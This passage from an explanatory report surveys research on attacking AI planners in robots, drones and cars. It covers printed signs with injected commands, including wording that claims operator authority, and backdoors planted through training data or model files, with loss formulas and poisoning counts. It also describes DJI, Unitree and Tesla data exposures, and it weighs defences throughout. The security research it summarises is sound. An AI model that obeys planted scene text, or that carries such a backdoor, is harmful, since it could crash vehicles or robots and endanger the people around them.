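Signs with written commands changed most of GPT-4o's decisions. In the driving task, they made InternVL only about 18 percentage points more likely to choose the attacker's action, because it often chose that action without them. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better reading ability.

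A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words fooled GPT-4o in 6.3 per cent of images, compared with 25.5 per cent for well-chosen words in plain colours. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a Spanish-English mix also worked in the team's examples, so some bystanders might not understand a sign that the model can read.

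The team also flew a simulated drone through complete landings. When there was no sign, the drone always chose the safe roof, but with a sign it landed on the hazardous one in 92 per cent of runs.

For comparison, the team computed a conventional adversarial patch with full access to a model. The patch changed the landing decision in 10 per cent of cases when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image, and in 40 per cent when it covered 64 per cent. But this test used a third model, LLaVA, so it does not show that words generally work better than patterns.

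### What the small vehicle shows

For a physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small robotic car with a camera in front. They put a second robotic vehicle in its path, so that the right decision was to stop, and placed a printed sign on the obstacle or beside it. They took photographs in different positions and lighting and recorded each model's decisions. GPT-4o's decision was to drive forward in 87.8 per cent of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside it. The rates for InternVL were 54.3 and 42.1 per cent.

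The test shows that the attack can work despite the effects of printing, poor light and camera distortion, and even when the model notices the obstacle. In one example, GPT-4o identified the other vehicle and warned of a possible collision, but still recommended going ahead because of the sign. Better object recognition alone would not have prevented that mistake.

The results apply much less to road cars. Even without a sign, GPT-4o directed the small car towards the obstacle in 4.3 per cent of cases and InternVL in 17.4 per cent, error rates too high for a car on public roads. The test planner was a general-purpose model with one camera, and the published rates measure its decisions, not crashes at road speed. In a hybrid design such as Waymo's, a separate fast system with lidar and radar might still stop the car, a backup that a small drone relying on its camera may lack.

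### Notes that claim authority

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested simpler attacks, without searching for the best wording or colours. They printed 20 different notes and photographed each on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The models wrote plans from the photographs, but the arm did not carry them out. In 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. The effective sample is smaller, because each model saw only 180 combinations of note, layout and command, repeated ten times.

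Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes worded as if they came from an operator, a safety rule or the system itself succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. More detailed commands from the operator could make the robot easier to mislead. Notes with a different sorting rule failed when the operator's command did not include a rule, but when it did, they succeeded in 38 per cent of trials with Gemini and 20 per cent with GPT-4o.

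The team split each success rate into how often the model's explanation mentioned the note and how often the model complied when its explanation mentioned the note.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied after mentioning it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Qwen mentioned the notes in its answers less often, and it also complied less often when it mentioned them. But the required format put the explanation after the chosen basket, so the explanation may justify the choice without revealing what caused it.

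Samarakoon and colleagues then tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack's success rate to 0.3 per cent for Gemini and 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o. Having the same model check its plan in a second call cut it to 2.9 and 4.1 per cent respectively. Masking all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack. None of the defences reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task never required the robot to read, whereas a robot that fetches medicine needs to read labels and a car needs to read road signs.

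### When a car should turn right

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three signs that all read "turn right". One guides a car around a roadblock, and ignoring it could cause a crash. Another is a parking sign irrelevant to the car's journey. An attacker put up the third to send the car off a cliff. Because the words are identical, the car has to use its surroundings and task to decide whether to obey.

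Burbano and colleagues considered authentication, which would let a machine accept instructions only from approved sources. They concluded that it suits closed settings, such as a household with known members. But on a public street, a car may have to obey a temporary sign held by a road worker it has never encountered.

Chang and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and smaller versions of Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek. They added helpful or misleading text to images and checked whether each model's plan moved closer to the goal in the text than to the user's goal. Most models could read more than 80 per cent of the added text when asked to, but many rarely used it in their plans. In the basic tests, the text was a caption in the bottom right corner of the image. Models may have neglected it partly because a caption doesn't look like a road sign.

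Existing filters protected the models from misleading text but also made them ignore useful text. On image-editing tasks with GPT-4o, a filter that removed every embedded instruction reduced the success rate of misleading text to zero, but the model also followed no helpful text. Conventional text-recognition software reduced the success rate of misleading text to between 1 and 5 per cent, but the model followed only 24 to 36 per cent of helpful text.

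### Observing, judging and acting

The defence that Chang and colleagues propose separates perception from decision. It calls the model three times:

1. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the image, without deciding what to do about them.
2. A judge compares the list with the user's instruction and classifies the text as helpful or misleading.
3. A planner follows the text if the judge called it helpful, and otherwise follows the user and disregards the text.

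The defence needs both the observer and the judge. With only the observer, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent with no defence. With only the judge, it followed almost no helpful text. The table shows the results for the complete defence.

| Model | Helpful text followed, before | Helpful text followed, after | Misleading text followed, before | Misleading text followed, after |
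|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 99.0% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 100.0% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 98.0% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.0% | 90.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3 | 5.0% | 91.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 3.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Chang and colleagues report that the defence kept more than 95 per cent of helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading text to about 3 per cent. In this comparison, the first figure holds for the four commercial models but not for the three smaller ones. The second figure is only a small improvement for most models, because they rarely followed misleading text even without the defence. Their main benefit was that they stopped ignoring helpful text. Stronger wording had misled GPT-4o in up to 28.7 per cent of cases, but with the defence no wording succeeded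 in more than 5.3 per cent.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge is the same model as the planner, with a prompt that the researchers wrote for each type of task. It assesses whether a sign is plausible and relevant but cannot check who put it there. A forged "road closed" sign in a believable place could therefore pass as helpful, and the planner would follow the sign instead of the user. The defence should work best against commands that make no sense in context.

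The main tests used 250 image-editing cases and 100 simulated household tasks. If the household sample had the same proportions as the full set, only about 25 of those tasks contained helpful text, so one mistake would change the rate by four percentage points. The driving tests used only two edited street scenes. Without the defence, the model followed a billboard that read "turn right" in one scene and decided to drive on despite a "road closed" sign in the other. The defence corrected both decisions, as well as one drone landing and two tasks with a real robot arm. These examples show that the method can work outside image editing, but they are too few to establish a success rate on the road.

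Chang and colleagues did not test attackers who had adapted to the defence. They argue that such attackers would have to deceive both the observer and the judge. But the observer is supposed to copy out every command, so the attacker only needs to deceive the judge. The copied command also reaches the judge as text and could again act as an instruction. The team found that this is why text falsely claiming the task was complete remained a problem. Notes that claimed authority over robot arms succeeded, which suggests another way to persuade a judge.

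The defence was much weaker against optimised noise, which needs no readable words. With full access to the Qwen model, attackers still succeeded in 34 to 56 per cent of cases, down from 85 to 94 per cent. The team's mathematical guarantee, based on randomised smoothing, covers only limited changes to pixel values, not a sign with a persuasive message.

Three calls also take longer than one. If each took half a second, a car at 40 km/h would travel about 17 metres before it had a plan. An attacker could try to increase the delay by placing text in the scene that makes the model reason for longer, an attack that *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies in robots.

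### Newer models and direct control

The general-purpose models attacked in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates may not apply to current ones. The results so far do not show steady improvement. GPT-5 resisted misleading text in the comparison above, but without the defence it also ignored nearly all the helpful text. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) placed objects with written commands in virtual and real rooms and streets and filmed them with moving cameras. Their attack worked on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of the defences they tried was reliable. However, the models mostly had to describe the scene rather than control a machine.

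A vision-language-action model outputs the movements themselves, whereas a planner outputs a plan. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, writes a short explanation and then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). A defence that checks a written plan before a controller carries it out would need changes to work with such a model.

A model's written explanation does not reliably show the path it plans. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two Alpamayo models in simulation by scrambling letters and words in the car's text instruction. This degraded the driven path in up to 72 per cent of cases. Changes in the explanation were only weakly related to changes in the path, and the path sometimes changed greatly while the explanation hardly did. The attack did not involve signs, and simple filtering rules substantially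 reduced its effect.

Most camera-based attacks on vision-language-action models, which output actions directly, have used computed patterns. *TRAP* (2026) used adversarial patches to change the intermediate reasoning of three robot models in simulation, making them carry out actions the attacker chose. This shows that an attacker can take over such a model, but not how often a plain written sign would do so.

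*Drive the Thoughts* proposes monitoring whether a car's explanation and its path agree. This check would miss a false sign that changed both in the same way.

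## Training data and model files tampered with before deployment

An attacker who can reach the training data or the model file can change the model itself before anyone installs it in a car or robot, whereas altered signs and written commands work on a finished model. The attacker usually aims to plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger, such as a red mug, comes into view.

### Training one model to behave in two ways

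To install a backdoor, the attacker adds a second loss to the ordinary one, for examples that contain the trigger. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the total as

L = average over clean examples of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · average over poisoned examples of ℓ(f(x′), y*)

Here x is a normal input and y the right action, while x′ contains the trigger and y* is the action the attacker wants. The clean term keeps the backdoor hidden by training the model to act correctly on normal inputs, since testing would quickly catch a model that always acted wrongly. The weight λ sets how strongly training emphasizes the response to the trigger.

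An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset cannot choose λ. Ordinary training gives the poisoned examples a relative weight of ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is their share of the data. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, the poisoned term counts for 1/99 as much as the clean one.

### BadVLA

*BadVLA* (2025) introduced the first backdoor attack designed for vision-language-action models, which output a robot's movements directly. It assumes that a customer pays an outside company to train the model and that the attacker controls the training, including the data and loss function.

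The attacker begins with the part of the model that processes images. Training keeps its output for normal images close to that of the original model, f₀, and pushes its output for images with the trigger as far away as possible:

minimise the average of ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² − α · the average of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The weight α balances the two aims. In the published example, the cosine similarity between the outputs with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only, so the rest learns to act on normal outputs but is never trained on those the trigger produces. The attacker does not have to specify a harmful movement. When the trigger appears, the robot arm starts moving normally, then drifts off course and misses its grasp.

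The main tests used OpenVLA, an open robot model, on simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. With a red mug as the trigger, the backdoored model completed 95 to 100 per cent of tasks when the mug was absent and at most 5 per cent when it was in view. A model without the backdoor completed 93 to 97 per cent with the mug in view, so the mug alone did not cause the failures.

Plain data poisoning failed in the same tests. When the researchers added trigger images labelled with random movements to the training data, the models could not complete any task, with or without the trigger. *BadVLA* therefore shows what a dishonest training company could do, but gives little evidence of what an outsider could do by only adding bad examples.

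### Surviving the buyer's own training

A company that downloads a robot model usually trains it further on its own tasks. This step, called fine-tuning, may erase a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survived, with average attack success of 91 to 98 per cent after fine-tuning on other sets of tasks. But when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a BadVLA model on clean data, attack success averaged 31.7 per cent on the same benchmark. They object that BadVLA assumes the attacker can influence the company's fine-tuning. The result evidently depends on how the company fine-tunes the model, so neither figure reliably predicts how well a backdoor will survive.

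Zhou and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning on clean data. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the arm's position and produce its movements, so they trained the backdoor only into the parts that hardly change. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.2 per cent for a backdoor trained into the whole model and 10.8 per cent for one trained only into the parts that change most.

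On a real robot arm, they report attack success of 79.8 per cent, but this score needs some care. Both papers calculate it as

(1 − success with trigger / normal model's success with trigger) × (success without trigger / normal model's success without trigger)

When the real arm had to knock over an object, the normal model succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts with the trigger in view and 46 per cent without it. The backdoored model succeeded in 8 per cent with the trigger and 44 per cent without it, which gives the attack a score of (1 − 8/45) × 44/46, or 78.6 per cent. The score does not reflect how unreliable the arm already was. Across three tasks, the trigger cut its success rate from 28 to about 5 per cent. The score also counts every failure as a success for the attacker, whether the arm stops harmlessly or hits something.

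### Making the robot do another job

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack, in which the robot ignores its instruction, picks up the trigger object and puts it on a plate. They poisoned only 1 per cent of the demonstrations, but they controlled the model's training and knew its parameters, which they used to optimise the trigger's surface pattern, size and position. In ordinary training, the clean and poisoned behaviour pulled the same weights in conflicting directions 68 per cent of the time, so they trained each behaviour into a separate set of added weights and then merged the two sets.

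The table shows how much each advantage helped on one model and one set of simulated tasks. The top row is an earlier method called GoBA.

| Trigger | Training | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Clean and poisoned data share weights | 7.6% |
| Fixed | Separate weights, then merged | 20.4% |
| Optimised | Clean and poisoned data share weights | 68.8% |
| Optimised | Separate weights, then merged | 86.4% |

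The trigger's design mattered more than the special training. GoBA rarely got the robot to finish the attacker's task, but its trigger made the robot fail its original task 93.6 per cent of the time. The arm usually moved towards the trigger object but failed afterwards. An attacker who only wants disruption may therefore need much less skill and access.

A physical robot arm trained on two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials with the trigger present, and failed its assigned task in 72. It also failed its assigned task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so the backdoor did not cause all of the 72 failures.

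A trigger can be an ordinary condition of the scene or the robot. *FlowHijack* (2026) used scene states such as an upturned cup or an open drawer. *State Backdoor* (2026) used the robot arm's starting position, so the camera image contains nothing suspicious. It reports more than 90 per cent success in experiments with five models and five real-world tasks.

### A rider who disappears

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a driving system that predicts the next few camera frames and plans a path from the prediction. They added an approaching delivery rider in a yellow helmet to the first four frames of training clips. They left the next four frames and the recorded driving unchanged, so the model learned to predict that this rider would vanish.

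With 5 per cent of the clips poisoned, the model erased the rider from its prediction in 92.5 per cent of test cases. In 86.2 per cent of all test cases, it erased the rider and the system planned to keep going. A clean model made both mistakes in 12.5 per cent of cases, and a model with 2.5 per cent of its clips poisoned made both in 70.0 per cent. On footage without the rider, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one, so an ordinary validation test would not have revealed the tampering.

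The backdoor was less precise than an attacker would want. The model also erased a rider in blue clothes in 34 per cent of cases and a yellow bicycle in 40 per cent, so tests with a variety of cyclists might expose the backdoor. All the tests used recorded footage from a front camera, and the team did not let the system drive, even in simulation.

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, put a backdoor in models that give written advice to a car's planner. When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the model recommended sudden acceleration in 92 per cent of cases, with false activations in only 0.3 per cent. In this scenario, the attacker supplies the finished model. The figures measure only the model's advice, not how the car would then drive.

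### Being accepted as someone else

In face recognition, the attacker usually wants the system to accept them as a particular other person, so just making it fail is not enough. The backdoor's trigger can be something the attacker wears or does. *FaceHack* (2020) used facial expressions and altered facial features as triggers, and installed the backdoor either through an outside trainer or by retraining an open model. A common expression would be a poor trigger, because innocent people who made it would keep matching the victim's account.

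*FaceHack* reports a high success rate for backdoor attacks on models that classify faces. Many deployed systems compare templates instead, including those of people who enrolled after training ended. In these systems, the backdoor has to make the attacker's template similar enough to match that of someone the model may never have seen. The trigger must also still work after the system straightens and crops the picture. A high success rate in a classification test does not show that an attack meets either requirement.

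Outsiders can seldom reach the training data of a face recognition system. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls poisoning this data "far from feasible" because attackers often know nothing about the system. It instead presents an attack on enrolment, in which the attacker gets a specially prepared face into the database. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) also attacks enrolment, using modified LED lamps to add coloured stripes to the victim's registration photographs. The stripes act as the backdoor's trigger. The researchers tested this attack on open models and two commercial systems, including Baidu's. Both attacks corrupt the stored record and leave the model unchanged, so inspecting the model would not reveal them.

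### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of a model's training data or a fixed number of examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained language models of four sizes from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

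The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. As a share of the training data, this is tiny and varies greatly with the size of the model:

| Model size | Training data | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% |

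The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 does not apply to every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) trained a language model to make hidden calls to software tools. It also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Anthropic describes the 250-document result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

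Poisoning may work differently with driving data. Producing gibberish is a simple response to a fixed phrase, while a car's model must recognise the trigger from many angles and keep following the attacker's plan as the scene changes. More complicated triggers also seem to need more poisoned data. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used the movements of nearby vehicles as a trigger and tested poisoned shares of 10 to 40 per cent. Triggers that involved more vehicles needed a higher share.

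*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports that poisoning 2.31 per cent of the training data gave an attacker almost complete control of a model that imitates demonstrations. The attack added a trigger only to examples where the demonstrator had pressed the accelerator. All the labels were correct, but the model learned to associate the trigger with accelerating.

It is also unclear whether poisoning a driving model depends on the number of poisoned clips or their share of the training data. Shuai and colleagues varied the amount of poison but kept the clean dataset the same size, so the number and share rose together. Their 5 per cent setting used about 1,700 poisoned clips in each pass through the data. With a manufacturer's dataset of 10 million clips, an attacker might need the same 1,700, or 0.017 per cent, if only the number matters, but would need 500,000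 if the share matters.

Training examples are harder to count in driving footage because a 20-second recording at 20 frames a second contains 400 images, many of them nearly identical. A manufacturer that selects for unusual footage could also discard poisoned clips, or give them extra weight if they look rare and useful.

### From scraped data to software updates

Text and images scraped from the web are the easiest training data for an outsider to alter. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set, far more than their own attack needed. Poisoned web data matters most for vision-language models, which learn from the web before being adapted to driving. A manufacturer's own recordings are harder to reach, but an attacker can still stage scenes for its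 cars to record.

Developers also buy demonstrations and labels from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but say that how feasible this would be is less well studied. Checking the labels would not be enough to rule out tampering, because the attacks on the imitation model and the driving predictor needed no false labels.

A downloaded model can arrive with a backdoor in its weights, as in the attack by Zhou and colleagues. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so loading a tampered file may compromise the developer's computer. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but the numbers can still encode a backdoor.

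Attackers could use software updates to reach vehicles already on the road. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a modern car's functions increasingly depend on software that many companies supply and update remotely. A compromised supplier could therefore affect a manufacturer whose own systems are secure.

Researchers carried out the backdoor attacks described here as experiments, which show that the methods work but not that criminals have used them on vehicles in service. Sghaier and colleagues mention a real crime, the theft of a Toyota RAV4 in 2022 through the car's internal data line, but it did not involve tampering with a learned model. After a crash, investigators who did not know a backdoor's trigger might see only an ordinary perception error, so an absence of reported cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

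### Records and signatures

Provenance records list where each piece of data and each model file came from and who changed it. They usually include a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. If someone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the records to find and remove everything that supplier delivered.

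These records do not show whether the contents were sound to begin with. In the "SHOP" sign scenario from the first section, an honest employee mislabels real photographs, and every record would be accurate even though the labels were wrong.

Digital signatures protect models and updates on their way to the machine. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the machine checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the file. This stops an outsider from replacing the model on a server or in transit, unless they have stolen the key. Signatures do not help if someone tampered with the model before it was signed. A company that downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it and signs the result will send the backdoor to its customers with a valid signature.

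### Searching for triggers

Other defences examine the model itself. In one common approach, a defender takes each possible answer and looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the model give that answer on almost every image. If one answer needs an unusually small change, the model may have a backdoor. This approach works best when the trigger is a small, fixed patch and the model chooses from a short list of answers.

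The triggers in *FaceHack* cover large areas of the face and can differ from picture to picture, and they got past every defence the researchers tried. Robot models are also hard to check, because they output continuous movements and so have no short list of answers to test. Searching images for a trigger would also miss one that consists of the robot arm's starting position.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack that works only when a particular starting position and a faint image pattern occur together. In 42 per cent of frames in the poisoned recordings, only one of the two is present and the action is correct, so the model learns to ignore either one alone. A defender who tests positions and images separately would probably miss the attack.

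### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes parts of a network that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because a backdoor may be using them. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) tested this on a face recognition model with a simple backdoor. The attack success rate fell from 83 to 11 per cent after pruning and to 3 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data. The dataset had only 14 pictures of each of 500 people, which the paper suggests made the model unusually prone to forgetting. The defences may therefore work less well on larger datasets. The paper's own attack ties the backdoor to parts of the network that normal recognition needs, and it survived both defences better than the simple backdoor did.

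Retraining has been only partly effective against backdoors in robot models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored model on clean data for 5,000 steps. The attacker's success rate fell from 86.4 to 73.4 per cent, but success on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent. Some of the apparent protection may come from the robot getting worse at handling objects.

Zhou and colleagues tested a defence that resets suspicious parts of the model. Resetting up to 20 per cent of them lowered attack success only from 95.3 to 90.4 per cent. Heavy image compression lowered it to 87.5 per cent, probably because a mug is still recognisable in a poor image. The researchers suggest that defenders could look for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning. But they also found that the same parts change very little in clean models, so this check could easily raise false alarms.

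## Robots and cars that expose what their cameras record

Many robots and cars send data to their makers' servers, and anyone who can read it there may be able to see inside homes. An attacker who only wants a machine's recordings doesn't have to fool its sensors or tamper with its model. The failures that allow this are mostly ordinary, such as a missing check in a server program or too many staff with access.

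### The DJI Romo

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI, with a PlayStation controller. The Romo communicates with its owner's phone through DJI's servers. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how this communication worked, and extracted his robot's token, the secret code that gave him access to its data. When his program connected with the token, thousands of robots belonging to other people also responded.

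Sean Hollister watched a demonstration on 10 February and described it in The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed...*. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. Each robot sent a message every three seconds with details such as its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had encountered. Hollister gave Azdoufal the serial number of a colleague's robot, and Azdoufal correctly reported that it was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent battery left. He also obtained an accurate floor plan of the home. He could reach more than 10,000 devices in total, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

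The evidence that the cameras were exposed is weaker. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the token gave access to live video and sound from nearly 7,000 homes. But the only live video Hollister saw came from Azdoufal's own robot, where it played without the security PIN. Azdoufal says he had tested remote viewing and control with a friend, but DJI had blocked both on other people's robots by the time of the demonstration. The company acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for strangers to see live video, so the flaw probably did expose the cameras, but no outside observer confirmed this across the fleet.

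### Authentication, authorisation and encryption

DJI's servers used a message broker, a program that passes messages between robots and apps. A request to read a robot's data should go through five steps:

1. The app connects to the broker and presents a token.
2. The broker checks that the token is genuine. This is authentication.
3. The app asks for messages from one or more robots.
4. The broker checks whether the token's owner may read messages from those robots. This is authorisation.
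5. The broker sends the messages over an encrypted connection.

DJI's broker did not properly limit which messages each client could access, so any client with a valid login could request the messages of every device on the network (DroneXL, 2026).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe own robots A, B and C, and Ana connects with the genuine token for robot A.

| Ana asks for data from | Is her token genuine? | Does she own the robot? | Result without authorisation | Result with authorisation |
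|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Yes | Yes | Broker sends it | Broker sends it |
| Robot B | Yes | No | Broker sends it | Broker refuses |
| Robot C | Yes | No | Broker sends it | Broker refuses |

If 7,000 robots each have a different owner, a correct system allows 7,000 owner-robot pairings. Without authorisation checks, it allows 49 million, because every owner's token works on every robot, and a thief needs only one token to reach the whole fleet.

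Encryption in transit protects messages from eavesdroppers on the way to and from the server, so a neighbour on Ben's Wi-Fi couldn't read robot B's messages. But the server decrypts those messages when they arrive. If it then sends them to Ana, it encrypts them again for her app, which can read them. Hollister wrote that everything was visible in cleartext, and DJI replied that it had always encrypted the connection. Both statements can be true because the encryption worked, but the server delivered the data to the wrong person.

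The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) calls this an authentication vulnerability. DJI's phrase, "a backend permission validation issue", is more accurate. Azdoufal's token was genuine, so stronger passwords would not have stopped him.

### What DJI fixed

DJI told The Verge that an internal review had found the flaw in late January and that it released fixes on 8 and 10 February. The first fix did not reach all of DJI's servers. On 10 February, the company said it had fixed the problem the previous week. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed Hollister thousands of robots still sending data. Azdoufal had lost access by the next morning. DroneXL reported that at least one other vulnerability was still open on 17 February.

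DJI initially attributed the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". Its later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. The company has not published the records behind either statement.

The Romo had already earned several security certificates in 2025. One was for ETSI EN 303 645, a consumer device standard that covers things like default passwords and secure updates, according to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*. The certificates evidently did not guarantee that DJI's servers checked who owned each robot.

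### Unitree's wireless flaw and telemetry

Unitree, another Chinese company, makes relatively affordable four-legged and humanoid robots. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of four models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* traces the problem to the wireless connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. All the robots used the same secret keys, so anyone who knew them could pose as an authorised user of any robot. The setup software also failed to check the text it received, which let an attacker run commands.

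This was partly an authentication failure, because the whole fleet shared one key, which could not be used to tell owners apart. The researchers' published demonstration only rebooted a robot, but they warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby without human help.

They had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris had previously found an undisclosed remote-access service in an older Unitree robot, the Go1. He told Axios that he could not tell whether the company had intended it for surveillance or had just been careless (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025).

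In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) recorded ten minutes of data from a G1 humanoid robot. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent about 4.6 kilobytes of telemetry (operating data that a machine sends to its maker) to outside servers without notifying its operator. The data covered the robot's battery, orientation, joint torque and temperature, and running software services.

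The team also found camera, microphone and lidar streams inside the robot, and software for sending video to the cloud, but could not confirm that any recordings left the robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), however, lists "recurrent audio capture to distant servers" among the reported behaviour.

The robot's reports, at 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes, average about 120 bits per second, far too little for continuous speech or video. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also give a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the same connection, which is more than 8,000 times as high and enough for compressed video. They don't explain the difference. The higher rate may have been a short burst, so the evidence doesn't establish whether the robot sent recordings.

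In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed another way to take over a G1. Unitree's cloud would unlock a robot's secret key for any logged-in account, without checking that the account's owner owned the robot (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). DJI had omitted the same kind of check. Laflamme combined Unitree's missing check with flaws in the robot's Bluetooth software to gain full control.

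This time Unitree cooperated, adding the ownership check that summer and paying Laflamme $5,000 for his findings. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix because each machine needs new software. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not identify a software release that fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

### Staff access to Tesla recordings

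Tesla employees misused recordings from customers' cars without needing to break in. Nine former employees told Reuters that groups of staff had shared the recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023, *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*). The recordings included a naked man approaching a car and a crash in which a Tesla hit a child on a bicycle.

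Tesla employed people to label objects in recordings so that its driving software could learn from them. The labelers needed to open the files, so a check like the one DJI lacked would have let them in. Tesla told customers that the recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees told Reuters that the program they used could show where a recording was made. A recording from a garage could therefore reveal the owner's address.

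Reuters could not obtain any of the shared images or establish how common the practice was. It contacted more than 300 former employees, and some said they had seen images shared only for legitimate work. Still, nine people described similar conduct, which is substantial evidence that it happened.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. US senators Markey and Blumenthal (2023) then wrote to ask whether Tesla's executives had known. When a car owner sued, Tesla's lawyers argued that he had not shown any improper use of data from his own car, and that owners could switch off camera data collection. A judge sent the case to arbitration, according to a Reuters story carried by XM.

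Tesla made its clearest changes before the investigation. It stopped receiving recordings from cars that were switched off, and it changed Sentry Mode, which films the surroundings of a parked car, after the Dutch privacy regulator began an inquiry. The Personal Data Authority's *Tesla makes camera settings more privacy-friendly after AP investigates* (2023) reports that the cameras are now off by default. These changes protect passers-by but do not limit which employees can open a recording once Tesla has it.

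### From watching a home to moving the robot

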